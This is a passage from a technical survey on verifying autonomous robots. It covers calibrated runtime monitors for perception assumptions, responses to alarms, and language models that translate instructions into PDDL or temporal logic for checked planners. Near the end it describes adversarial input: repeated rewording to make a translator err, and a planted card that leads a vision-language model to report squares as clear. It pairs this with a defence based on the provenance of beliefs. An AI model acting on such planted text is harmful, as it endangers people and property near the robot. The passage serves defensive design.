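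One of the two test systems is a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. The first assumption is that the vehicle's distance and heading lie in the region for which the proof succeeded. A particle filter keeps many guesses about the distance and heading, and gives more weight to those that fit the sensor readings. The confidence in this assumption is the share of the total weight on guesses inside the verified region. The second assumption is that the model correctly describes how the vehicle moves and measures. A monitor for this assumption tests whether the last four readings could have come from the model. In a third of the runs, a fin got stuck, which breaks the second assumption.

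For calibration they use Platt scaling, which resembles temperature scaling but has two parameters, c and d. It replaces a confidence m with

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c × log(m / (1 − m)) + d))

They also introduce an error measure that counts only overconfidence, because a false alarm is safe and a missed one is not. For a monitor M and an assumption A, the conservative calibration error is

CCE = max over p of [p − P(A | M = p)]

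If a monitor outputs 0.9 and the assumption then holds 70% of the time, the CCE is at least 0.2.

The simplest way to combine two confidences is to multiply them, which is correct if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent. Another is a weighted average that gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. Ruchkin and colleagues say that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. Whether this is right depends on the formula, as the table shows for two assumptions that each hold 90% of the time.

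| Violations | Both assumptions hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 99% |
| Always occur together | 90% | 90% |
| Never occur together | 80% | 100% |

If the proof needs both assumptions and a shared cause can make both fail, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which is a safe error. The last column applies to redundant sensors, where the proof needs only one to work. Its 99% estimate assumes the sensors fail independently, so it is too high if fog disables both.

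Multiplication also comes with a bound. If e₁ and e₂ are the two monitors' maximum calibration errors and their product is x, then

P(A₁ and A₂ | M₁M₂ = x) ≥ max(0, x − e₁) × max(0, x − e₂)

The bound holds because neither confidence can be lower than the product of the two. It also requires the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. With perfectly calibrated monitors, a combined confidence of 0.9 guarantees 81%, and one of 0.5 guarantees 25%. The underwater vehicle's monitors had measured errors of 0.41 and 0.32, which lower the guarantee at 0.9 to 29%. The bound is therefore too loose to certify this system, and the evidence for the method comes from the tests.

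The second test system is Mountain Car, with noisy position and speed readings instead of a camera. The car has to reach the top of a hill that is sometimes steeper than the proof assumes. The table shows how well each confidence predicted whether the system would stay safe, which for the car means reaching the top in time. The ranking score is the chance that a moment that turned out safe gets a higher confidence than one that turned out unsafe, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The CCE is measured against actual safety, and a negative value means the confidence did not overstate safety in any range of scores.

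| Confidence | Car: ranking | Car: CCE | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The product did better than either monitor alone on every measure in the table. The weighted average was the most overconfident, because high confidence in one assumption can offset low confidence in the other. Logistic regression was the least overconfident, but it needs recordings in which both monitors ran together. With the product, separate teams can develop the monitors.

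Ruchkin and colleagues also tried penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, the CCE of the product fell to −0.08, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.31, so it would raise many more needless alarms. For the car, the CCE hardly changed. The second monitor became more cautious on average, but less so when its confidence was above 0.9, where overconfidence does the most harm. They suggest treating such monitors as an early warning, not as the final assessment of safety.

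Neither test includes a learned perception system. In both, the neural network is the controller, and the sensors output a few noisy numbers instead of images. To use the method with a camera, engineers would need a calibrated monitor for the assumption about the camera, and detectors of unfamiliar input are not already calibrated to that assumption.

### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm during testing can lead to a better model. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop in which the developer revises the broken assumption, generates a new model, checks the agent again, and returns to testing with the new monitor. If the revised assumption is weaker, the property may no longer hold, as with the second cruise control agent. If it doesn't hold, the developer has to change the agent.

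After deployment, the system has to respond at once. There are several options, and each needs something that the alarm may have put in doubt:

- **Switching to a backup controller** helps only if the backup doesn't rely on the same faulty perception. A backup that uses the same camera network would fail along with the main controller.
- **Handing over to a person** takes time and an attentive operator. The car in Tempe had neither when its alert sounded.
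- **Stopping** suits a wheeled robot in an empty room. It can be dangerous on a motorway, and an aircraft in flight can't do it.
- **Reasoning about the current situation** may show that the violation is harmless. Ferrando and colleagues note that pressing both pedals breaks an assumption but need not cause a crash, and they leave the problem of telling harmless violations from dangerous ones to later work.

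In a BDI system, the monitor can send its alarm to the agent as a percept, such as `assumption_broken`, and the designer can write plans for it. A verifier could then check that

□ (**B** assumption_broken → ◇ **B** stopped)

The check has to use the unstructured environment model. In the structured model no assumption ever fails, so the alarm never arrives and the property holds even if the agent has no plan for stopping.

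### Missed alarms in the guarantee

Suppose a proof shows that a car does no harm while its perception assumption holds. Let v be the chance that the assumption fails during a trip, d the chance that the monitor detects the failure in time, q the chance of a false alarm on a trip where the assumption holds, and g the chance that the response to an alarm itself causes harm. Then

P(harm) ≤ v(1 − d) + v × d × g + (1 − v) × q × g

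With v = 1%, d = 90%, q = 10% and g = 1%, the risk is at most 0.21%, compared with 1% without a monitor. Undetected failures account for about half of the 0.21%, and false alarms for most of the rest. If the engineers make the monitor more sensitive, so that d rises to 99% and q to 50%, the limit rises to 0.51%, because the car now makes a slightly risky manoeuvre on half its trips.

Of these numbers, d is the hardest to measure. Testers can repeatedly switch off a sensor or jam a fin and count the alarms, but this gives the detection rate only for the failures they thought of. A failure must also count as missed if the alarm comes too late. The cruise control monitor reported every violation of its rule, but if a driver accelerates into the car ahead, there may be no time to respond.

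The value of d can also change in service. Continuous assurance means keeping the evidence for a safety claim up to date after a system enters service. In the scheme from the 2025 survey by Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, the proof about the model doesn't change during operation, but the assumption can stop holding, so a monitor has to keep estimating whether it still holds. However, engineers calibrate the monitor on earlier data, so a shift in the data that spoils the classifier's calibration may spoil the monitor's too.

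The test that Peper and colleagues proposed in 2025 for new environments could reveal this, because it uses freshly labelled data. Labelling the recordings in which the monitor raised an alarm shows how many alarms were false. To estimate how many failures the monitor missed, the team also has to label a random sample of the recordings without alarms, even though labelling is expensive.

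## Language models that translate text and scenes for a checked planner

Every classifier so far picks from a list of labels that its designer wrote, but a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, isn't limited to such a list. It can translate an operator's instruction from ordinary words into the notation that a symbolic program needs. A vision-language model, which also accepts pictures, can do the same for a scene. The program is often a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal.

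Two common notations are the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and linear temporal logic (LTL). PDDL splits a task into two files. The domain file gives the object types, the predicates, and the preconditions and effects of each action. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. The starting facts serve as beliefs. LTL, the logic of □ and ◇, can state a goal and the order of its parts in a formula.

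### Goals, beliefs and plans

A language model can do three jobs for a planner, and a checker covers each to a different extent.

| Job | Errors that a checker catches | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Turn an instruction into a goal or formula | Bad syntax, undeclared names, a goal that no plan can reach | A reachable goal that the operator didn't mean |
| Turn a description or picture into beliefs | Bad syntax, undeclared names, facts that leave no possible plan | A false fact that makes a bad plan look possible |
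| Propose a plan | Any step whose preconditions fail, any plan that misses the stated goal | None, if the goal, the beliefs and the domain file are right |

When a language model writes a planner's starting facts, leaving out a true fact and adding a false one have different effects. For example, a model might read a shift report and write the starting facts for a warehouse robot. If it leaves out the fact that square 4 is clear, the planner, which treats unlisted facts as false, takes a detour or reports that no plan exists. If it adds that fact when a pallet is on the square, the planner returns a plan that is valid given the listed facts but sends the robot into the pallet. If the predicate were `blocked` instead of `clear`, the omission would be the dangerous error, because the planner would treat the square as clear. Designers of Gwendolen guards face the same choice between a predicate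 and its opposite.

LLM+P (Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the language model only to translate and left the search to a classical planner. LLM-Modulo (2024) used the language model to generate ideas and relied on sound external checkers for correctness. Both responded to evidence that language models plan badly alone. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found that plausible plans often failed validation, and that plans got worse when a model criticised its own work but better when an external checker did.

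Their own tests show that the models still make many errors a checker would need to catch. They gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary English. A hidden PDDL model for each task determined whether each action was possible. In the offline version, the system wrote a whole plan. In the online version, an agent used separate tools to inspect and change the state, and one impossible action ended the episode. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline, but no agent solved more than 40% online. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed episodes ended with a violated precondition. Success varied more between models than between prompting methods, so these rates may not hold for stronger models.

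Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in under 10% of episodes. The LLM-Modulo arrangement is particularly weak here because a checker's rejections of individual plans don't prove that no plan exists. A planner that searches exhaustively can prove this, at least for tasks with finitely many states.

### A valid plan for the wrong goal

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, translate the instruction "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" as

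◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd))

Here `p_red_box` is true when the robot picks up the red box, `storage` when it is in the storage area, and `pd` when it puts down what it is carrying. The inner ◇ means that the robot must put something down in storage after it picks up the box.

Suppose a language model writes this instead:

◇p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd)

Both parts of the instruction are present, but the order is gone. The robot happens to be in storage, holding a bottle from its last job, and its gripper can hold only one thing. The planner returns the shortest plan that satisfies the formula:

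| Step | Action | Part of the formula satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put down the bottle | ◇(storage ∧ pd) |
| 2 | Drive to the red box | none |
| 3 | Pick up the red box | ◇p_red_box |

The checker confirms that each action is possible and that the plan satisfies the formula. The robot then stops outside the storage area with the red box in its gripper. The correct formula would also have required it to drive back and put the box down. Every step after the translation worked correctly, and the agent's belief that it has achieved its goal is true, but the language model translated the goal incorrectly.

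Sundarsingh and colleagues' formula has a milder form of the same fault, because `pd` doesn't name an object. Suppose the operator also wants the bottle in storage and the robot starts with an empty gripper. The robot could pick up the red box, put it straight back down, and deliver only the bottle. This plan satisfies the formulas for both instructions and is shorter than delivering both objects. A single proposition that is true only when the red box is in storage would rule this plan out.

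### Output that parses and output that is right

*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) uses separate measures for whether a generated problem file is parsable (follows the syntax), solvable (a planner can process it) and equivalent (matches a reference in structure and meaning). The best-known evidence that a file can pass one of these measures and fail another is from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark of English descriptions paired with PDDL problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced problem files that seemed correct for 94.4% of the descriptions, but only 24.8% were correct. The benchmark covers three toy domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls or paint floor tiles.

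Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, repeated the comparison with newer models. Their pipeline accepts a file if it parses, uses only the names and types in the domain file, yields a plan that a validator confirms, and passes a check by a second language model, which compares it with the description. If any check fails, the first model gets the error report and up to two more attempts. The table shows final results for prompts without a solved example. The last two columns are for tasks with durations or quantities such as fuel.

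| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: same meaning as reference | Timed and numeric: accepted | Timed and numeric: same structure as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 27% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 98% | 7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

On Planetarium's toy domains, the two stronger models have nearly closed the gap. The last column counts only files that match the reference exactly apart from the names of objects, so the 93% of GPT-5.5's files that failed may include faithful ones. On another set of tasks, adding one solved example to the prompt raised GPT-5.5's exact matches from 67% to 98%, while the pipeline accepted every file both times. The example shows the benchmark's conventions, so many of the earlier mismatches were probably differences of convention. Some mismatches do matter, such as the missing optimisation targets in timed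 and numeric tasks. Without a target for saving fuel, a planner can return a valid plan that wastes it. Rosa and colleagues note that their descriptions are much more formal than the way people normally write.

The second language model was the only check in the pipeline that compared the file with the description. In a hand audit of 24 files, its verdict was right for 13. It accepted 12 files, 3 of which were unfaithful to the description, and rejected 12, 8 of which were faithful. Rejecting a faithful file does harm because it triggers a repair, and in one set of GPT-4.1-mini runs, repairs lowered the share of exact matches from 67% to 57%.

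Results for temporal logic show a similar gap. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a translator whose output had correct syntax in 93.7% of cases. In 86.2% of cases, the output also passed automatic checks that at least one run satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. Only 27.8% of the outputs had the right meaning, so at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed every check were wrong. *LTLGuard* (2026) constrains small open models to produce valid syntax and gives them relevant examples. For Mistral-7B, this raised the share of outputs with valid syntax from 10% to 92.8%, but the share with the right meaning only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

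Translators often get a formula's operators right but its names wrong. For "always avoid the loading bay", a translator may produce the correct form □¬p but attach p to the wrong place. *GinSign* (2025) scores the form and the names separately. In a warehouse domain, an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, got the form right every time, but only 38.8% of its formulas had both the form and the names right. *GinSign*'s own method reached 95%. Names connect a formula to the agent's beliefs, so a wrong name has the same effect as wrong coordinates in `human(2,1)`.

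### Language models inside BDI agents

Designers can also put a language model inside a BDI agent. In their October 2025 survey, Agiollo and Omicini sort such systems by the part of the reasoning cycle that the learned model serves. They include many agents that their designers never described as BDI, such as agents that keep their picture of the world as text, which is something close to a set of beliefs. They also warn against "eliminativism", the tendency to drop notions such as belief and goal once a model seems to work without them. Dropping explicit beliefs would be a practical loss for a verifier, because a property such as □ (**A** accelerate → **B** safe) means nothing for a program without them.

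How much of a belief-level guarantee survives depends on how the language model's output enters the agent program. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes a library for calling language models from ASTRA, an agent programming language. Its BeliefRAG feature searches the agent's beliefs for information to add to the prompt. The plans are still ordinary code. If the designer converts each response into one of a fixed list of percepts, a model checker such as AJPF could try every percept at every call, as it does with sensor readings. The resulting guarantee would hold however bad the responses were. If the response enters the program as free text, the checker can't list every possible response to try.

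NatBDI, which *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes, puts the learned model somewhere more delicate. Developers write its plans in a restricted form of English. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, decides whether the agent's beliefs satisfy a plan's condition. In Gwendolen, the interpreter tests a guard by exact matching, so a proof can rely on the result. In NatBDI, the inference model might judge that "the square was clear this morning" implies "the square is clear". The agent could then enter a square without believing that it is clear at present, which would break the belief-level guarantee itself and not only the perception assumption. (ChatBDI, another system in the same survey, builds on the Jason interpreter.)

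Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, proposes that a generative model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but that the surrounding program must adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules. In his example, an agent responds to overheating batteries in a fleet of vehicles. A language model suggests a cause and a remedy, and other components check the suggestion against known failure modes and simulate it. The agent can carry out only reversible commands within set limits, and if any check fails, it takes no action and alerts a person. These checks limit the harm from a wrong belief, but a wrong diagnosis that leads to a permitted command still passes.

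### Checking a translation

A program can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent by searching for a run that satisfies one but not the other. For the two formulas about the red box, the three-step plan is such a run. Testers use this search to compare a model's output with a reference formula. In operation there is no reference formula, only an English instruction. Sundarsingh and colleagues define a formula as equivalent to an instruction if exactly the same plans satisfy both, but no program can search the plans that satisfy an English instruction.

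Even in testing, it can be hard to define when a translation is equivalent to its reference formula. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) points out that when a translator invents its own proposition names, a faithful formula may share no names with the reference. The two then cannot be compared formally, so the evaluation uses a language model as judge. References can also disagree with each other, and in *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found 114 instructions in a standard benchmark that each appeared with conflicting reference formulas.

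Wang and colleagues combine two checks that work without a reference:

- **Agreement among samples.** The translator produces five formulas for the same instruction, and a program groups the equivalent ones. If four of the five agree, the score is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, and a higher score is more suspicious.
- **Translating back.** A language model turns the formula into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning.

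One test of these checks used GPT-5.2 to translate instructions into signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits. It got 48% of them wrong. When its samples disagreed, 77.8% of the translations were wrong, but when they agreed, 37.5% still were. The samples come from one model, so if it mistranslates a phrase once, it will often do so every time. Translating back catches some of these errors. The chance that a wrong translation got a more suspicious score than a right one was 0.66 using agreement alone, 0.63 using translating back alone and 0.71 using the average of the two scores, while guessing would give 0.5. With the averaged score, that chance was 0.92 for a specialised translator of spatial instructions.

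A person could compare the two sentences instead of a model, and Rosa and colleagues suggest that future systems explain the generated file to the user. But an accurate English version of the faulty formula would be "at some point pick up the red box, and at some point put something down in storage", which a busy operator might approve. A language model might also reword this as the sentence the operator expects. Showing the operator the plan would work better here, since the operator can see that a robot holding the red box outside storage hasn't finished. If two sampled formulas disagree, the equivalence checker can supply a run that satisfies only one of them, and the operator can say whether that run would count as success.

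Wang and colleagues turn their score into a rule for withholding a translation. They choose the loosest threshold τ for which

(n × R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration instructions, R(τ) is the share of them that the threshold would accept although the formula is wrong, and α is the designer's limit. This method, conformal risk control, guarantees that the chance of accepting a wrong formula is at most α on average, if the new instruction comes from the same source as the calibration set.

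That chance is a share of all instructions, including rejected ones. With α at 10%, the rule accepted 34.7% of the signal temporal logic translations, so as many as 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong. For LTL, where the translator was wrong more than half the time, the rule accepted nothing. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on instructions of one difficulty and tested on another, the risk exceeded 10% in four of the six pairings and reached 15.1%. A filter that rejects instructions unlike the calibration set brought the risk below 10% in three of those four. It did not lower the risk in the worst pairing, where they calibrated on complex instructions and tested on simpler ones.

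### Asking which reading is meant

If the system withholds a translation, the robot can't carry out the operator's instruction. When the instruction has only a few possible readings, the robot can ask the operator which one is meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, in which a language model proposes several plans and conformal prediction selects the plausible ones. If more than one remains, the robot asks a person to choose.

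Sundarsingh and colleagues apply the idea to each piece of an LTL formula:

1. A language model receives the instruction and the formula so far, and answers several times with the next operator or proposition.
2. A program discards invalid answers, merges those with similar meanings, and counts how often each remaining answer occurs.
3. Answers that occur often enough form a prediction set. If the set has one member, that member goes into the formula.
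4. If it has several, a second language model produces its own set, and the program keeps only the answers that both contain.
5. If several still remain, the user chooses. If none is right, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

In their example, the five answers for the third piece are `p_red_box` twice, `p_red_package`, `p_green_bottle` and one invalid string. The program merges the red package with the red box, so the red box has 75% of the valid answers and the green bottle has 25%. If the calibrated cut-off is below 25%, both objects stay in the set.

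Each formula counts as one example, as in calibration on complete robot runs, and its score is the lowest frequency that either model gave to a correct piece. In tests, the method had a 99% success rate and a 0.378% rate of asking the user for help. In one comparison, consulting the second model before asking the user reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5% to 4%.

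The guarantee requires the user to recognise the right answer, in addition to the usual condition on the calibration data. The merging step creates a further risk. It removes "red package" because the name resembles "red box", but a warehouse may contain both. The method receives the instruction and the robot's list of skills, but not a list of what is in the building, so it can't tell whether the two names refer to the same object. If they don't, the user would never be asked to choose between them.

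A robot may also understand the instruction and be unable to carry it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that KnowNo assumes the robot can execute whichever plan the person picks. In their system, a learned controller suggests ten possible movements. A second learned model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words. The vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions, together with the option "none of the above". The prediction set determines what happens next:

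- With one movement in the set, the robot carries it out.
- With several members, the robot asks a question.
- With only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to demonstrate the movement, and the controller learns from the correction.

Yuan and colleagues also calibrate the prediction set to contain every acceptable option with a chosen probability, 85% in their tests. An ordinary prediction set needs to include only one true label. If a user says "move the cup to a bin" and there are two bins, an ordinary set could correctly contain just the left bin, and the robot would guess. Including both bins makes the robot ask which one to use.

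They tested instructions on two real tasks, one with cups and one with blocks. In the task of putting cups into bins, an uncalibrated vision-language model improved on the controller's success rate by 45% for clear instructions but by only 15% for ambiguous ones. Adding calibration and questions raised success on the ambiguous ones by another 15%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Their theorem assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would really do, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the predicted outcome or its description. The 85% also allows a wrong choice in about one task in seven.

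### How these errors differ from a classifier's

TaxiNet's heading estimate has three possible values, so testers can describe its errors with nine counts, one for each pair of true and estimated values. A language model that translates instructions into formulas has no fixed list of inputs or outputs. Testers can measure that it gets 48% of instructions wrong, but to build a probabilistic model of its errors, they also need to know how often each wrong formula replaces each right one. Most of these pairs will never occur in a test set.

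A designer can bring back a fixed list by having the translator sort each instruction into one of a set of standard patterns and then fill in the arguments. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) lists translators that work this way, though it reports that language models are now the most common way to produce temporal logic. Testers can draw up a confusion matrix for the patterns, and another for the names used as arguments if those also come from a fixed list. Some instructions fit no pattern, so the translator needs its own "none of the above" option.

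A wrong goal also lasts longer than a perception error. The search robot gets a new camera image a tenth of a second later and can correct its mistake, but the warehouse robot translates its instruction once and follows the result for the whole job. Nothing it later perceives contradicts the goal, because a goal doesn't describe the world.

The largest difference is that somebody may have written the input to mislead, whereas fog isn't designed to fool a classifier. A person can try one sentence after another until a translator makes the mistake they want. The text need not come from the operator. A vision-language model might read a card on a crate stating that the next ten squares are clear, and report them as clear. Conformal guarantees don't cover deliberately misleading input, since it doesn't come from the same source as the calibration data. A filter for unusual instructions offers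 little protection against a sentence that looks ordinary.

Nowaczyk recommends giving each component narrow permissions and recording where every stored item came from. A BDI program can do this with separate beliefs. The warehouse robot could use `reported_clear` for squares that a text describes as clear and `scanned_clear` for squares that the laser scanner has measured, and a verifier could check that

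□ (**A** enter(X,Y) → **B** scanned_clear(X,Y))

in an environment model where `reported_clear` can arrive at any time. If only the scanner's code can add `scanned_clear`, no text that the robot reads can make it enter a square that the scanner hasn't reported clear. The text can still send it to the wrong box.
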